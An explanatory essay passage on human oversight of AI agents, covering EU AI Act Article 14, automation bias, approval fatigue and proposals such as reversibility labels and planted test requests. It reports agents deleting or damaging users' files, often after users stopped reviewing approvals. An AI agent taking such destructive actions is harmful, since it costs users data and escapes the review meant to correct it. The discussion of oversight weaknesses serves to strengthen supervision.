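Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the National Law Review, high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside these categories. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

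- understand its abilities and limits, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law's closest equivalent to requiring a second pilot is a stricter rule in Article 14 for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

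None of this applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14.

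Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent it. Article 14 also doesn't specify what share of a system's errors its overseers must catch. The committee writing the technical standards could address this by having companies plant errors and report how many their overseers catch.

### Where the comparison with autopilots fails

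An airline crew chooses the autopilot's path and can check it against the instruments. A programmer who asks an AI agent to fix a bug sets the goal but leaves the method to the agent. The programmer has no comparable instruments to show whether a 2,000-line change is correct, and the agent may have written the tests too. At 400 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need five hours to check a change that the agent may have written in minutes.

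Pilots also supervise one aircraft at a time, while an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four agents at once and checks on them when necessary. He goes back to reviewing each item himself when the work affects other teams.

Some of an agent's work is easy to check. A traveller can see whether an agent has booked the right flight, even if finding it took hundreds of steps. Supervision is hardest when the result looks plausible and checking it takes about as much skill and time as doing the work.

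### Do supervisors of software have enough time?

Software can usually stop safely, which is a great advantage over aircraft and cars. A command can wait overnight for approval. Logs can record each step, and programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo a bad change days later. On this view, the comparison with drivers is too pessimistic, because a programmer doesn't need to catch an error within seconds.

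*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes making better use of this advantage by showing in each permission request whether the action can be undone, so that people could concentrate on the actions that can't. It also warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

The optimists are right about a lot of programming, but an agent can also send a message, make a payment or delete files that nobody has backed up. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a short command can start a script whose contents the user has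 never seen.

People also don't always use the time they have. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were waiting for approval, and 86% of the testers approved them anyway. It would probably work better to let an automated check handle routine commands and ask a person to approve only the plan and any action that is hard to undo. A programmer who gets five such requests a day can spend five minutes on each and finish in under half an hour.

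Employers could also plant an occasional harmless test request to check whether reviewers are still reading the requests. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. With these tests, reviewers would also see bad requests more often, which should make them more willing to refuse one.
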